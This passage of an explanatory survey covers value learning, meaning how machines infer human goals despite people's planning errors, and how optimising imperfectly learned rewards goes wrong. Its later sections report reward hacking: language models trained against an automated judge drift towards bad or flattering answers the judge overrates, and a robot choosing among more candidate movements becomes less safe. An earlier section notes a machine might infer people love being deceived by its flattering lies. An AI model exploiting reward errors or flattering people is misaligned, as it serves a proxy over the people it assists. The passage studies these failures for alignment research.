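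That conclusion fits the noise-free demonstrators but not the noisy ones. The exact planner scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator was the noisy version of the optimal planner, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learning methods. An exact planner with the right kind of noise might have done much better, but the experiment didn't include one. The results show that an exact planner can beat a learned one if its model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong, but can lose by a wide margin if that model is badly wrong.

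The exact planner came closest to the optimal demonstrator's values but was the worst at predicting its behaviour. On new maps it got only 26% of the demonstrator's actions right, while guessing randomly among the five possible actions would get 20%.

A learner could score highly by finding the square with the highest reward, even if it misjudged the other six. Shah explained to Filan that a planner mostly needed to know which square was best, since it could walk there and stay. The researchers suspect this is why assuming optimality worked so well for noise-free demonstrators, who usually reached that square in the end. But a machine that helps with a career or a city has to get many trade-offs right.

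The simulated people were also easier to learn from than real ones. The researchers made each bias by changing one part of value iteration, the procedure the network imitates, and each simulated person had the same bias on all 8,000 maps. No real person will supply 8,000 complete policies, let alone a reliable record of what they wanted for 7,000 of them. Shah told Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, that he wouldn't call the results great. He didn't think they proved that the approach would never work, but he didn't think they justified putting more resources into it either, and he leaned towards the negative side.

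### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues later reran the same test without a planner. Their network takes in a policy and returns a reward for every square. They trained it on 5,000 policies with known rewards and checked its progress on another 2,000. Over 30 runs, it came close to the maximum for every demonstrator and matched or beat the original method with known rewards in all twelve cases. They suggest it did better because it didn't have to learn a planner and then run it backwards. Most of the loss Shah and colleagues attributed to the neural planner was therefore avoidable, at least for a learner with thousands of known rewards.

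Schwarzer and colleagues also tried demonstrators who did something close to the opposite of what they wanted. A simulated robot arm drew a circle around the mirror image of its goal, and the network still inferred the goal's location. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93 for closeness to the goal, against 0.96 for one trained on the true rewards. In another test, the arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still learned to move the object, scoring 0.82 against 0.90 with the true rewards.

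Negation causes no trouble here because the training examples show that this kind of demonstrator circles the wrong place. But the method works only if later demonstrators behave like those in the examples. If a later demonstrator went directly to their goal, the network could easily send the robot to the opposite side. The true rewards came from the simulator, and the researchers describe learning from estimated rewards as an important open problem.

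### Real people and narrower planners

Researchers working with data from real people have usually fixed the planner's general form and learned only a few things about it. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume a planning procedure that improves its answer the longer it runs. They infer each person's goals and how long that person runs the procedure, which is the inference budget. For the walker in the café town, the budget would be the two-step limit.

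The method did at least as well as noisy rationality in three tests: inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also rose and fell with measures of skill and difficulty, which makes it more plausible that they reflect a real limit on thinking. In chess, though, we already know the players want to win, so it is much easier to tell a limit from a preference.

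In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) study simple movements, such as aiming at a target. They assume that people combine what they see with prior beliefs, allow for their own unsteadiness, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Finding that action is often slow, so the researchers train a network in advance to return it for any combination of beliefs, unsteadiness and losses. Where an exact solution exists, using the network instead leads to almost the same conclusions about the person. After ten minutes of training, it takes about ten seconds to draw 20,000 possible explanations of a typical set of 60 trials.

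With this method, Straub and colleagues inferred people's costs from three real experiments, and the inferred costs could explain habits such as regularly falling short of a target. That comes closer to recovering something people care about than most work on human data. But beliefs and costs can still be hard to separate. Someone who keeps sliding a puck short of the target might dislike the effort, or might expect targets to be nearer than they are. The method also assumes that people choose optimally given their beliefs and costs, so it can't detect bad planning.

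An assistant may not need to separate every bias from every preference. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that infers a person's biases and rewards together while giving advice, so it can focus on the uncertainties that affect the next decision.

The Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe has parameters only for travellers' route preferences, not for their errors, so a habit of misjudging traffic could be mistaken for a preference for certain roads.

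### Predicting millions of choices

Christiano's easy goal inference problem starts from a complete table of what someone would do in any situation. Psychologists have since begun to build something like a rough version of that table for people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, reads the instructions and everything a participant has seen and done so far, then predicts the participant's next choice.

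Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur also predicted choices fairly well in some kinds of experiment it hadn't trained on, including one on logical reasoning. It doesn't output a reward function, and its training doesn't require it to distinguish mistakes from preferences.

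Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. In one task about when to explore unfamiliar options, Binz and colleagues found that when Centaur made all the choices itself, it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on the same task, Centaur failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. In a card-sorting task, Centaur also kept using outdated rules more than people do.

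Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested whether such models need to be so large and whether they use information about the task. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, although larger models were clearly better in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with placeholders, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned. This is good evidence that the models do more than continue a pattern of button presses. Oh and Gobet still say that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are, so that psychologists can judge how much a proper theory could still improve.

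Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a theory of how people choose between two products with ratings from four experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model didn't. In these cases, people went against the majority of the ratings and followed a more reliable expert. They then wrote a short formula that combined counting the positive ratings with trusting the best experts, and it fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. A learner could use this technique to find systematic patterns that noisy rationality models as random error. But someone would still have to decide whether counting ratings is a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

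Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, go further towards a model that people can understand. Their model, CORE, combines a few established ideas about memory, such as storing only what it failed to predict and forgetting at different speeds in different contexts. They fitted it to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicted new choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the parameters. When CORE took part in the experiments, it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they tested, including four of the six that concerned planning.

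The quantities inside CORE describe how fast it learns and how long it remembers. They may help explain some human errors, but none of them represents what a person wants. CORE predicts a button press from a record of an experiment without first separating the person's goals from their planning. A machine therefore couldn't find out what someone would choose with better planning by improving their memory in the model.

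### A utility function fitted to the predictions

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) extracts a utility function from a large pretrained model. The data come from 1,000 American adults who filled in 26 lists of choices about risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money with others. In one type of list, every row offers a choice between the same lottery ticket and a sum of money, and the sum rises from row to row. Each person's answer to a list can be summarised by the row where they switch from one option to the other.

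Aguiar hides a person's answers in one of these areas and has the model predict them from that person's answers elsewhere and other people's answers. A single utility function, fitted to the model's internal representation, then predicts 66% of answers to within two rows, compared with 40% for guessing the typical answer to each list. When Aguiar leaves an area out while fitting the utility function, the function still predicts 63% of answers there. So people's choices about risk, time and fairness seem to have enough in common for one formula to predict much about all three.

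The formula itself is

V(s) = −|s − μ|

where s is the share of rows on which the person takes a given option, and μ is the share that the model treats as ideal for that person on that list. Aguiar estimates μ from the choices people actually make. It then follows from the formula that a person's best answer is close to the one the model expects them to give. This resembles the greedy pair, whose reward function gives a point for doing whatever the person does. If someone's impatience leads them to take a small payment today, V will rate taking it highly, and a machine that maximised V would take it for them.

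That means the utility function can't be used to correct a systematic bias in people's answers, though this isn't a flaw for Aguiar's purpose of unifying economists' models of choice. Random shocks account for the rest of the behaviour, as in the economists' version of noisy rationality.

The large behavioural datasets may still be useful for learning planners, because many of their experiments pay points or money by known rules. A researcher could treat those payments as known rewards, learn how people fall short of maximising them, and use the result to interpret choices where the rewards are unknown. None of these projects does that. It would require assuming that people plan their lives in much the same way as they play short laboratory games, and that participants were trying to earn the payments, although some may have pressed buttons at random to finish sooner.

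## Evidence and assumptions from beyond behaviour

Theorem 1 also applies when people infer each other's goals, yet they do this every day, and fairly well. People who see the walker turn in at café A don't wonder whether the walker really wanted the pit. In *Normative assumptions*, an essay on regret, Armstrong notes that people's judgements about each other often agree, and often seem to predict what happens next. For example, almost everyone considers it a mistake, rather than a value, to let a random number affect what you pay for chocolate.

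If people can do this, they must be relying on something besides behaviour, and perhaps a machine could rely on it too.

### How people read each other

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the normative assumptions that people share. According to Armstrong's essay, a learner can build such an assumption into its prior or apply it as an extra update after certain observations. Either way, no observation can show that the assumption is false. Armstrong therefore treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of someone's reward function, and would judge them by whether the resulting definition seems right to us.

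One likely assumption is that people tend to pursue what they want. A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* imagined two people running businesses, one trying to make a profit and the other trying to make a loss but always doing the opposite of what would achieve it. The reader didn't expect to be able to tell them apart and doubted that they differed in any relevant way. Shah replied that he wouldn't believe the description of the second person, perhaps because people are born with a strong prior against it.

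Another reader suggested that we simulate other people using our own minds, which are similar to theirs. To interpret the walker, you imagine standing at junction 1 and wanting various things, and notice which of those desires would lead you to choose café A. You use your own planner, so you don't need a description of it. This rules out any planner very unlike yours, including all the degenerate ones. It can even allow for errors that nobody has named, if you make them too.

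The reader's evidence was that people have more trouble inferring the goals of someone whose brain works unusually. Simulation would also explain why we tend to assume that others think as we do. This explanation doesn't really conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's answer, since "other people work like me" is itself a normative assumption. But a machine doesn't have a mind like ours to run the simulation on. It would need a model of a person in which it could change what the person wants. Centaur is good at predicting choices, but it has no setting for what the person wants.

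### Regret and other things people say

An obvious alternative is to ask people. They often volunteer the information anyway, by saying that they regret something. (Regret here is the feeling, not the lost value that researchers call by the same name.)

Armstrong imagines someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they're happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They have no influence over which present they get, and to a learner that observes only behaviour, "I'm happy" is just another action. If the person is either fully rational or fully anti-rational, meaning that they always do what serves their goals worst, four explanations fit this behaviour.

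| Planner | Prefers | Wants to | Excluded if expressed regret is sincere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Sword | Tell the truth | No |
| Rational | iPhone | Mislead | Yes |
| Anti-rational | Sword | Mislead, but blurts out the truth | No |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | Tell the truth, but always says the opposite | Yes |

If the learner trusts the person's regret, it can work out which present they prefer but not whether they are rational. It can make progress on their rationality if the person can also affect which present they get. Someone who tries to get the sword and then says they're happy with it could be rational throughout. The rival explanation, that they are rational about getting presents but anti-rational about discussing them, takes a longer program to describe. So although a preference for simplicity couldn't pick out the true values alone, it becomes useful once the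 learner trusts expressions of regret.

However, people aren't always sincere. Someone who has just unwrapped an iPhone in front of a beloved relative will probably say they're delighted, even if they aren't. Designers could add exceptions for such occasions, but the assumption would then become complicated, and the inference would rely less on simplicity. One reader also pointed out that we learn nothing about a person's preferences from their regret if they regret every choice. Armstrong adds that regret has to be balanced against other assumptions, or the machine will merely minimise regret.

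Training a learner to recognise insincerity doesn't avoid the problem. In a second essay, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that a database of labelled lies consists of more human statements. If we doubt someone's claim about their values, we have the same reason to doubt their claim that they were telling the truth. Having other people label the statements introduces their biases.

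The second essay also asks what makes people call something a bias. Imagine three experiments in which a buyer offers more or less for the same product:

- The buyer has just heard a high or low random number.
- The seller has just complimented or insulted the buyer.
- The seller has complimented or insulted the buyer, and everyone knows that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

Armstrong calls the first change in price a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the second something in between. The buyer's behaviour could be identical in all three, so the distinction depends on whether we think the cause *ought* to matter to the price. Armstrong suggests that much of what we call rationality is a theory about what shouldn't matter. A reader pointed out that a person who greatly enjoyed hearing a number and being swayed by it could rationally pay extra for the experience. We call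 the effect a bias because we believe people don't care about that experience, and this belief doesn't come from the prices they pay.

### When words and actions disagree

Shah suggested assuming that a learner's inferences from someone's speech mostly agree with its inferences from their actions. A learner that takes the walker's talk of lunch literally can then reject the planner that always seeks the lowest reward, because under that planner the walker's actions would imply that the walker likes pits. But the learner also needs a rule for cases where words and actions conflict.

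Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A learner that uses only her words will infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, and one that uses only her actions will infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of them will be wrong.

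The standard Bayesian approach multiplies the two likelihoods:

P(R | speech, actions) ∝ P(R) × P(speech | R) × P(actions | R)

When speech and actions conflict, every reward function makes one or the other extremely unlikely. The inferred reward then depends on exactly how unlikely, and a rough model of human behaviour is least reliable at estimating such small probabilities. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer a learner that becomes less certain and considers reward functions that compromise between the two.

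Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. Each penalty column in the table scores the flights under a different set of weights, and the lowest number marks the best flight. The first two penalty columns use the researchers' weights for Alice's words and actions, and the other two use compromises.

| Flight | Words: 1 per dollar, 9 per hour | Actions: 9 per dollar, 1 per hour | 1 per dollar, 1 per hour | 1 per dollar, 2 per hour |
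| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 10 | 19 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 7 | 12 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 8 | 10 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 10 | 11 |

Each flight is best under one set of weights. A learner that considered only the first two would never offer Alice either of the middle flights, though she may well want one of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should consider all four and ask Alice before booking.

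The method looks for reward functions that would produce behaviour between what the two sources imply. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between caution and giving the machine enough information to act on. It has to assume that the sources are probably right where they agree, or the machine could hardly do anything, so it is vulnerable to errors that affect both. If Alice overlooks the cost of getting to the airport both when she talks about flights and when she books them, the learner will leave it out too.

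### Judgements by other people

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and proposes learning the assumptions that people already use to interpret each other. For instance, people largely agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. A machine that learned how people make such judgements could apply the method to anyone, whereas learning one person's values would help little with the next person's. It would also reject all the degenerate pairs, because nobody interprets people that way.

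Observers can all make the same mistake, though. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and that people fail to see some of their own. Before anyone had heard of anchoring, an observer who saw a shopper pay a high price for chocolate would have concluded that the shopper really liked it.

A reader of Armstrong's essay argued that the proposal only moves the difficulty. Suppose I think you have one set of values, but with more time and information I would conclude that you have another. A machine that copies my present judgement would be wrong about your values. To reach the better judgement, it has to know how my reasoning falls short, which is the original problem applied to me instead of you. Armstrong agreed that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than finding the basic components of their preferences, but thought both were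 possible.

Shah raised a related question about where the data would come from. Everything people say about each other is part of their behaviour, and Theorem 1 already assumes the learner knows all of that behaviour. Armstrong's answer is to look at how people reach decisions as well as what they decide.

### Reading Alice's algorithm

In the poker game between another Alice and Bob, Alice's call could mean that she wants Bob's money or that she wants to charm him by losing. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob might hold would beat her hand. But suppose his confident betting, considered alone, suggests she has a 20% chance of winning.

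Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice might be following:

- The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards. It calls if the chance is above 50%, and otherwise folds.
- The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour. It calls if the chance is *below* 50%, and otherwise folds.

The money program gets 99.9% and the love program gets 20%, but both call. Anyone who can read the code sees immediately what Alice wants, even though her action is the same. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the code contains information that the policy doesn't.

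But reading the code works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the variable "chance of winning" is renamed x, so that the money program calls when x is above 50%. If x is in fact her chance of losing, the same code describes someone who calls in order to lose. Philosophers call the question of what a symbol refers to the *symbol grounding problem*, and it arises for brains too, because their variables aren't labelled.

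Armstrong hopes to identify internal variables by finding out which facts about the world they predict. An experimenter could give Alice better cards and see whether her internal variable x rises. That should distinguish winning from losing, but winning is harder to separate from annoying Bob if Bob sulks whenever he loses. Alice's chances of doing each would rise and fall together in every hand, so x could stand for either.

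Looking inside the brain can also show that someone compares outcomes, which counts against a planner that ignores its reward function. It doesn't automatically rule out a planner that minimises the negated reward function, because a mechanism that picks the highest value of x also picks the lowest value of −x. We still have to assume that people want whatever the mechanism steers them towards, which seems very reasonable.

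### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong later turned this idea into a research programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the right assumptions and definitions.

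The basic unit is a *partial preference*. People constantly build small mental models of situations, real or imagined, and label some outcomes in them as better than others. An example is wishing to be rich rather than poor, with everything else the same. The programme's main normative assumption is that these labels count as preferences. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect the person's partial preferences and their strengths, including ones that the person would form in answer to a short hypothetical question. Longer questioning might create preferences that weren't there before.
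2. Work out what the mental models refer to in the real world.
3. Group similar preferences together, and extend them to situations the person has never thought about.
4. Use the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, to raise or lower the weight of the others.
5. Add everything up into one utility function.

According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure starts with the most abstract preferences and works down, changing its own rules after each level.

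Suppose someone passing the doughnut shop wants a doughnut with a strength of 6 and a healthy lunch with a strength of 4, but also wishes that temptation had less influence on them. If that wish halves the strength of their desire for the doughnut to 3, they prefer lunch overall. If the wish reduces it by only a quarter, to 4.5, they prefer the doughnut. The programme has to set how much such wishes count, and this determines whether choosing the doughnut was a mistake.

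Armstrong prefers to give an unwanted preference a very low weight rather than delete it, worrying about where a habit of deleting preferences might lead. After applying the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong thinks there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

The reader who objected to learning from other people's judgements also had several worries about this programme. People's mental models contain mistakes, so a machine that copied someone's ideas about engineering could be no better at engineering than that person. A machine that considers far more options than a person would also push those models into situations where they give bad answers. And if I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model of you with its own labels of better and worse, and the machine mustn't mistake those labels for mine.

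Armstrong replied with the example of a person who thinks, "If someone is drowning, I should help them." The central meaning is clear enough for a machine to act on it, even by means the person has never heard of. This answers the worry about engineering quite well, but it is less helpful in unusual cases, where the meaning of "someone" or "help" may be unclear. The reader expected most neuroscientists to say that their field couldn't identify such models within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

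### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, puts more weight on people's wishes about how others interpret them. In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner gives the example of a smoker. A model in which the smoker wants cigarettes predicts their behaviour well, but the smoker would like others to see the cigarettes as an addiction rather than something they truly want.

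Steiner's sketch begins with a huge variety of models that predict the world, each including an account of what the person values. One model might treat "dancing", "eating" and "taking the bus" as basic activities, list dancing as something the person likes, and predict that they'll eat, catch a bus and dance. Initial rules score the models on criteria such as simplicity, predictive accuracy and agreement with examples that people have labelled as good. The machine combines the values from the best models, looks for preferences about the modelling itself, adjusts the rules slightly to respect them, and repeats the process.

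This should help with manipulation, which Steiner thinks simpler methods handle badly. A machine built on the assumption that people can't be manipulated may infer from their high ratings of its flattering lies that they love being deceived. Calling something manipulation means that the person wouldn't endorse the preference it produced, so the machine can't identify manipulation without learning which of their preferences people endorse.

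The plan assumes that people are right about how others should model them. A gambler might want everyone to see the losses as bad luck, and a machine that used that model would not help the gambler. The starting rules matter too, because the machine uses them to infer the wishes that will later change the rules. Steiner describes the sketch as depending on several miracles. Nobody knows, for instance, which preferences the machine should treat as biases at the start, or how to translate values expressed in human concepts into the machine's concepts.

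### Asking people how they want to live

Wei Dai proposed, in response to *What is ambitious value learning?*, first asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, then learning their utility function only from lives lived under those conditions. People might ask for a safe and supportive place to think, talk to others and solve philosophical problems, with some help from the AI but nothing pushing them hard in any direction.

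Shah had pointed out that this trusts what people say about how they want to live. He thought it better than most error models, but said it could fail, for example if people said they wanted autonomy and freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

Dai agreed, and wanted autonomy only because there was no safe way to let an AI make such arguments. If there were, Dai might be glad not to have to work everything out alone. Shah replied that the inferred utility function could still be close enough to lead to a great future.

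The second stage needs an error model too, because people in a pleasant retreat still forget things and give in to temptation, though they would presumably make fewer serious mistakes there and have time to correct them. The proposal may also rule out the degenerate pairs less firmly than it seems to, because the learner has to take people's statements about how they want to live at face value. The example of the anti-rational person with the sword shows that this is already an assumption.

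### Language models as judges of error

Developers train language models on text in which people explain what they were trying to do, apologise, give advice and criticise each other's decisions. A model trained on this text can probably reproduce many of the judgements that Armstrong wanted to extract, without anyone writing down the underlying assumptions. It would presumably rule out the idea that the walker wants to be in the pit. It could also help with harder questions, such as whether the walker is short-sighted or finds each step tiring. Most people don't mind walking a little further to a better café, so short-sightedness is the more likely explanation, unless the walker has a bad knee.

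Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 still applies when the evidence is text, because writing is human behaviour too. A designer who asks a language model whether something was a mistake makes a normative assumption by deciding to trust the answer.

Steiner doubts that a model that imitates what people write about values is enough. Such a model doesn't separate what people value from what they think and say. It might not approve the particular steps that lead to a cure for cancer, since people wouldn't know to approve them. Steiner accepts that asking the model clever questions, or having access to its internal workings, might still produce judgements we'd be happy with.

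Language models have had a fairly modest role in experiments so far, such as flagging possible biases for Horter and colleagues or suggesting intentions for Zandonati and colleagues' planner to score.

### Demonstrations on request

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model in a similar way, but its robot also asks the person for more evidence. Someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding it through the movement. They keep the cup upright, but pass at varying distances from a laptop. Either they don't care about the laptop, or they couldn't attend to everything at once.

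The researchers use a version of noisy rationality with a separate β for each feature of the task:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ₁ is how much the person cares about it, and β₁ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product β₁θ₁ affects the movement, so someone who cares but isn't paying attention moves exactly like someone who doesn't care. This is another example of the ambiguity between planner and reward function.

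The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It compares this variation with that of simulated people who do and don't care about the feature. It then names the feature it's uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others.

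In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four important features, and could request up to five more. It generally learned the true rewards faster than robots that asked about features at random. In some tests the researchers added four irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, and GPT-5.2 had to keep only the features it was sure a typical person would consider necessary. The robot still matched or beat those that asked at random. But a filter like this could easily discard something that matters to only a few people, and the robot would then never ask them about it.

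Merker and colleagues also tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm, and each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. The table shows how much the extra demonstrations changed the quality of the learned rewards, on a scale where 1 is roughly the gap between the worst and best movements.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in quality | People who liked this condition best |
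| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 | 5 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 5 |

The gain from naming the feature is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted everything equally, ignoring the difference in attention, the third condition scored −0.017, about the same as the others. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences weren't significant. So it's unclear how much the explanations improved the demonstrations, as opposed to helping the learner interpret them.

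The study was also easier than real use, because the researchers told everyone the four goals beforehand and the robot always named the right feature. Naming the feature did affect how people responded. Those who were told it nearly always reported concentrating on it, whereas people who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified what it had got wrong.

The special weighting is an error model, and the robot's request helps make it accurate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, apply the same idea to comparisons, using human studies to test whether researchers can get people to express their preferences more in the way a learning algorithm assumes. That could be much easier than finding a model that fits people as they are. This approach works best for errors caused by inattention or misunderstanding the question,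 because someone who can see only two steps ahead will still miss café B when a robot asks them to think carefully about cafés.

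## Perfect planning toward values learned imperfectly

The argument for exceeding human performance assumes that the machine has learned the right reward function. In practice the learned function would be at least slightly wrong, if only because the machine's model of human error was slightly wrong too. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah says that an inexact reward function could still lead to a result only very slightly worse than the best. A reader expected inferred values to fail in the same way as handwritten ones, through *Goodhart's law*: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

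Either could be right, depending on what the errors look like and how many options the machine searches.

### Picking the highest of a thousand estimates

Suppose a machine compares 1,000 options that are all worth 0 to someone. Its estimate of each option's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine picks the option with the highest estimate, which is about 3.2 on average, even though that option is actually worth 0.

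This does no harm, because every option was equally good. Now suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate then averages 4.6, but the chosen option is worth only about half that, 2.3. The best of the thousand is worth 3.2 on average and a random one is worth 0. The machine overestimates the value of its choice, but it still gets most of the possible gain.

An error that is the same for every option has no effect on the choice. If the 1,000 worthless options fall into ten groups and each group shares one error, the top estimate averages only 1.5. But correlated errors can also do more damage than independent ones. For example, a learner that slightly undervalues rest will overrate every plan with long working hours, and the longer the hours, the larger the error. A thorough search will then favour plans with extremely long hours.

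Rare, large errors are also dangerous. Suppose the true values and errors are the same as in the second example, except that one option in 1,000 is a trap that the machine rates at 10 but is really worth −10.

| Options the machine compares | Chance that they include a trap | Average estimate of its choice | Average true value of its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
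| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −5.5 |

The estimates are equally accurate in every row. Searching more widely improves the result at first, then makes it much worse, while the machine's estimate of the result keeps rising.

### When a small error limits the loss

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the machine can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate its choice by at most ε, so it loses at most 2ε. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) includes an example in which the loss reaches this limit. Two actions are truly worth 2ε and 0, but the machine rates both at ε and breaks the tie in favor of the worse one. Over a plan of H steps, the errors can add up, and the limit becomes 2Hε.

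But training usually measures the average error on some set of data, not the largest error anywhere. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. They also prove that, for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward function can be that accurate and still lead to high regret.

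These results are compatible because "low enough" depends on how rare the rarest option is. If every option makes up at least 1 in 1,000 of the data, an average error below 0.001 guarantees the learner misjudges no option by more than 1. If some option appears only once in a billion, the average error must be below a billionth to guarantee the same.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model trained against an automated judge. In the simplest case, good answers are worth 0 and bad answers are worth −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive score. Training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(β × that score), where β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the original model's answers is bad, the judge scores bad answers at 1, and β is 10. After training, the odds are 22 to 1 in favour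 of a bad answer, even though the judge's mean squared error on the original model's answers was only 0.004.

Their general bound is

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × variance of the judge's error

where regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Coverage is roughly the largest factor by which training could make an answer more common than it was among the answers that experts checked. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore ask experts to check answers that the trained model might come to favour. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, this reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors, while checking typical answers didn't. The method assumes that the judge is within some known distance of the truth, which developers usually can't verify. It also needs experts who can recognise a good answer, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function in the same way.

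Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that errors about initially rare answers hardly affect training. The conclusions differ because Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training finds the exact optimum, whereas Shang and colleagues study gradual training for a limited time, which seldom reaches the rare answers. Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors help. Training can stall on mediocre answers, and a reward function that underrates those answers keeps it moving towards better ones. A perfect planner wouldn't stall, so it wouldn't benefit from such errors, and it would find the rare answers no matter how rare they were.

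### What happens as planning improves

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision problems. They made wrong reward functions at various distances from the true one by blending pairs of random reward functions, then planned for each wrong function with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

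They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and improving a policy means moving through the solid in the direction of the reward function. If the wrong reward function's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one's, the first stretch improves both rewards. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

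A planner that stops early enough can avoid the fall, and in these experiments it always did. But it needs to know an upper limit on the angle between the two reward functions, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop if the reward under *any* function within that angle would start to fall, even though the true reward might have kept rising.

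*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possibilities besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

A recent robot experiment closely resembles the selection example. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose up to 75 movements at a time, score each by predicting its outcome, and carry out the one with the highest score. The scores rewarded progress and penalised safety violations, such as touching a simulated human hand. They then added errors to the predictions.

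Choosing from 75 movements instead of 1 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error. With perfect predictions, the share rose to 49.8%, so the errors roughly halved the gain. Violations fell from 10.3% to only 9.1% with the errors, but to 4.5% with perfect predictions.

Some groups of tasks did get worse. In one involving human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidate movements rose from 30 to 75. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. A safety filter wouldn't have solved it. With one kind of error, even rejecting every movement with a predicted violation led to an unsafe choice 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

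It helped somewhat to make the robot's choice of movements deliberately noisy, using the noisy-rationality formula this time as a safety measure. For one kind of error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, but no single level of noise was best for every kind.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

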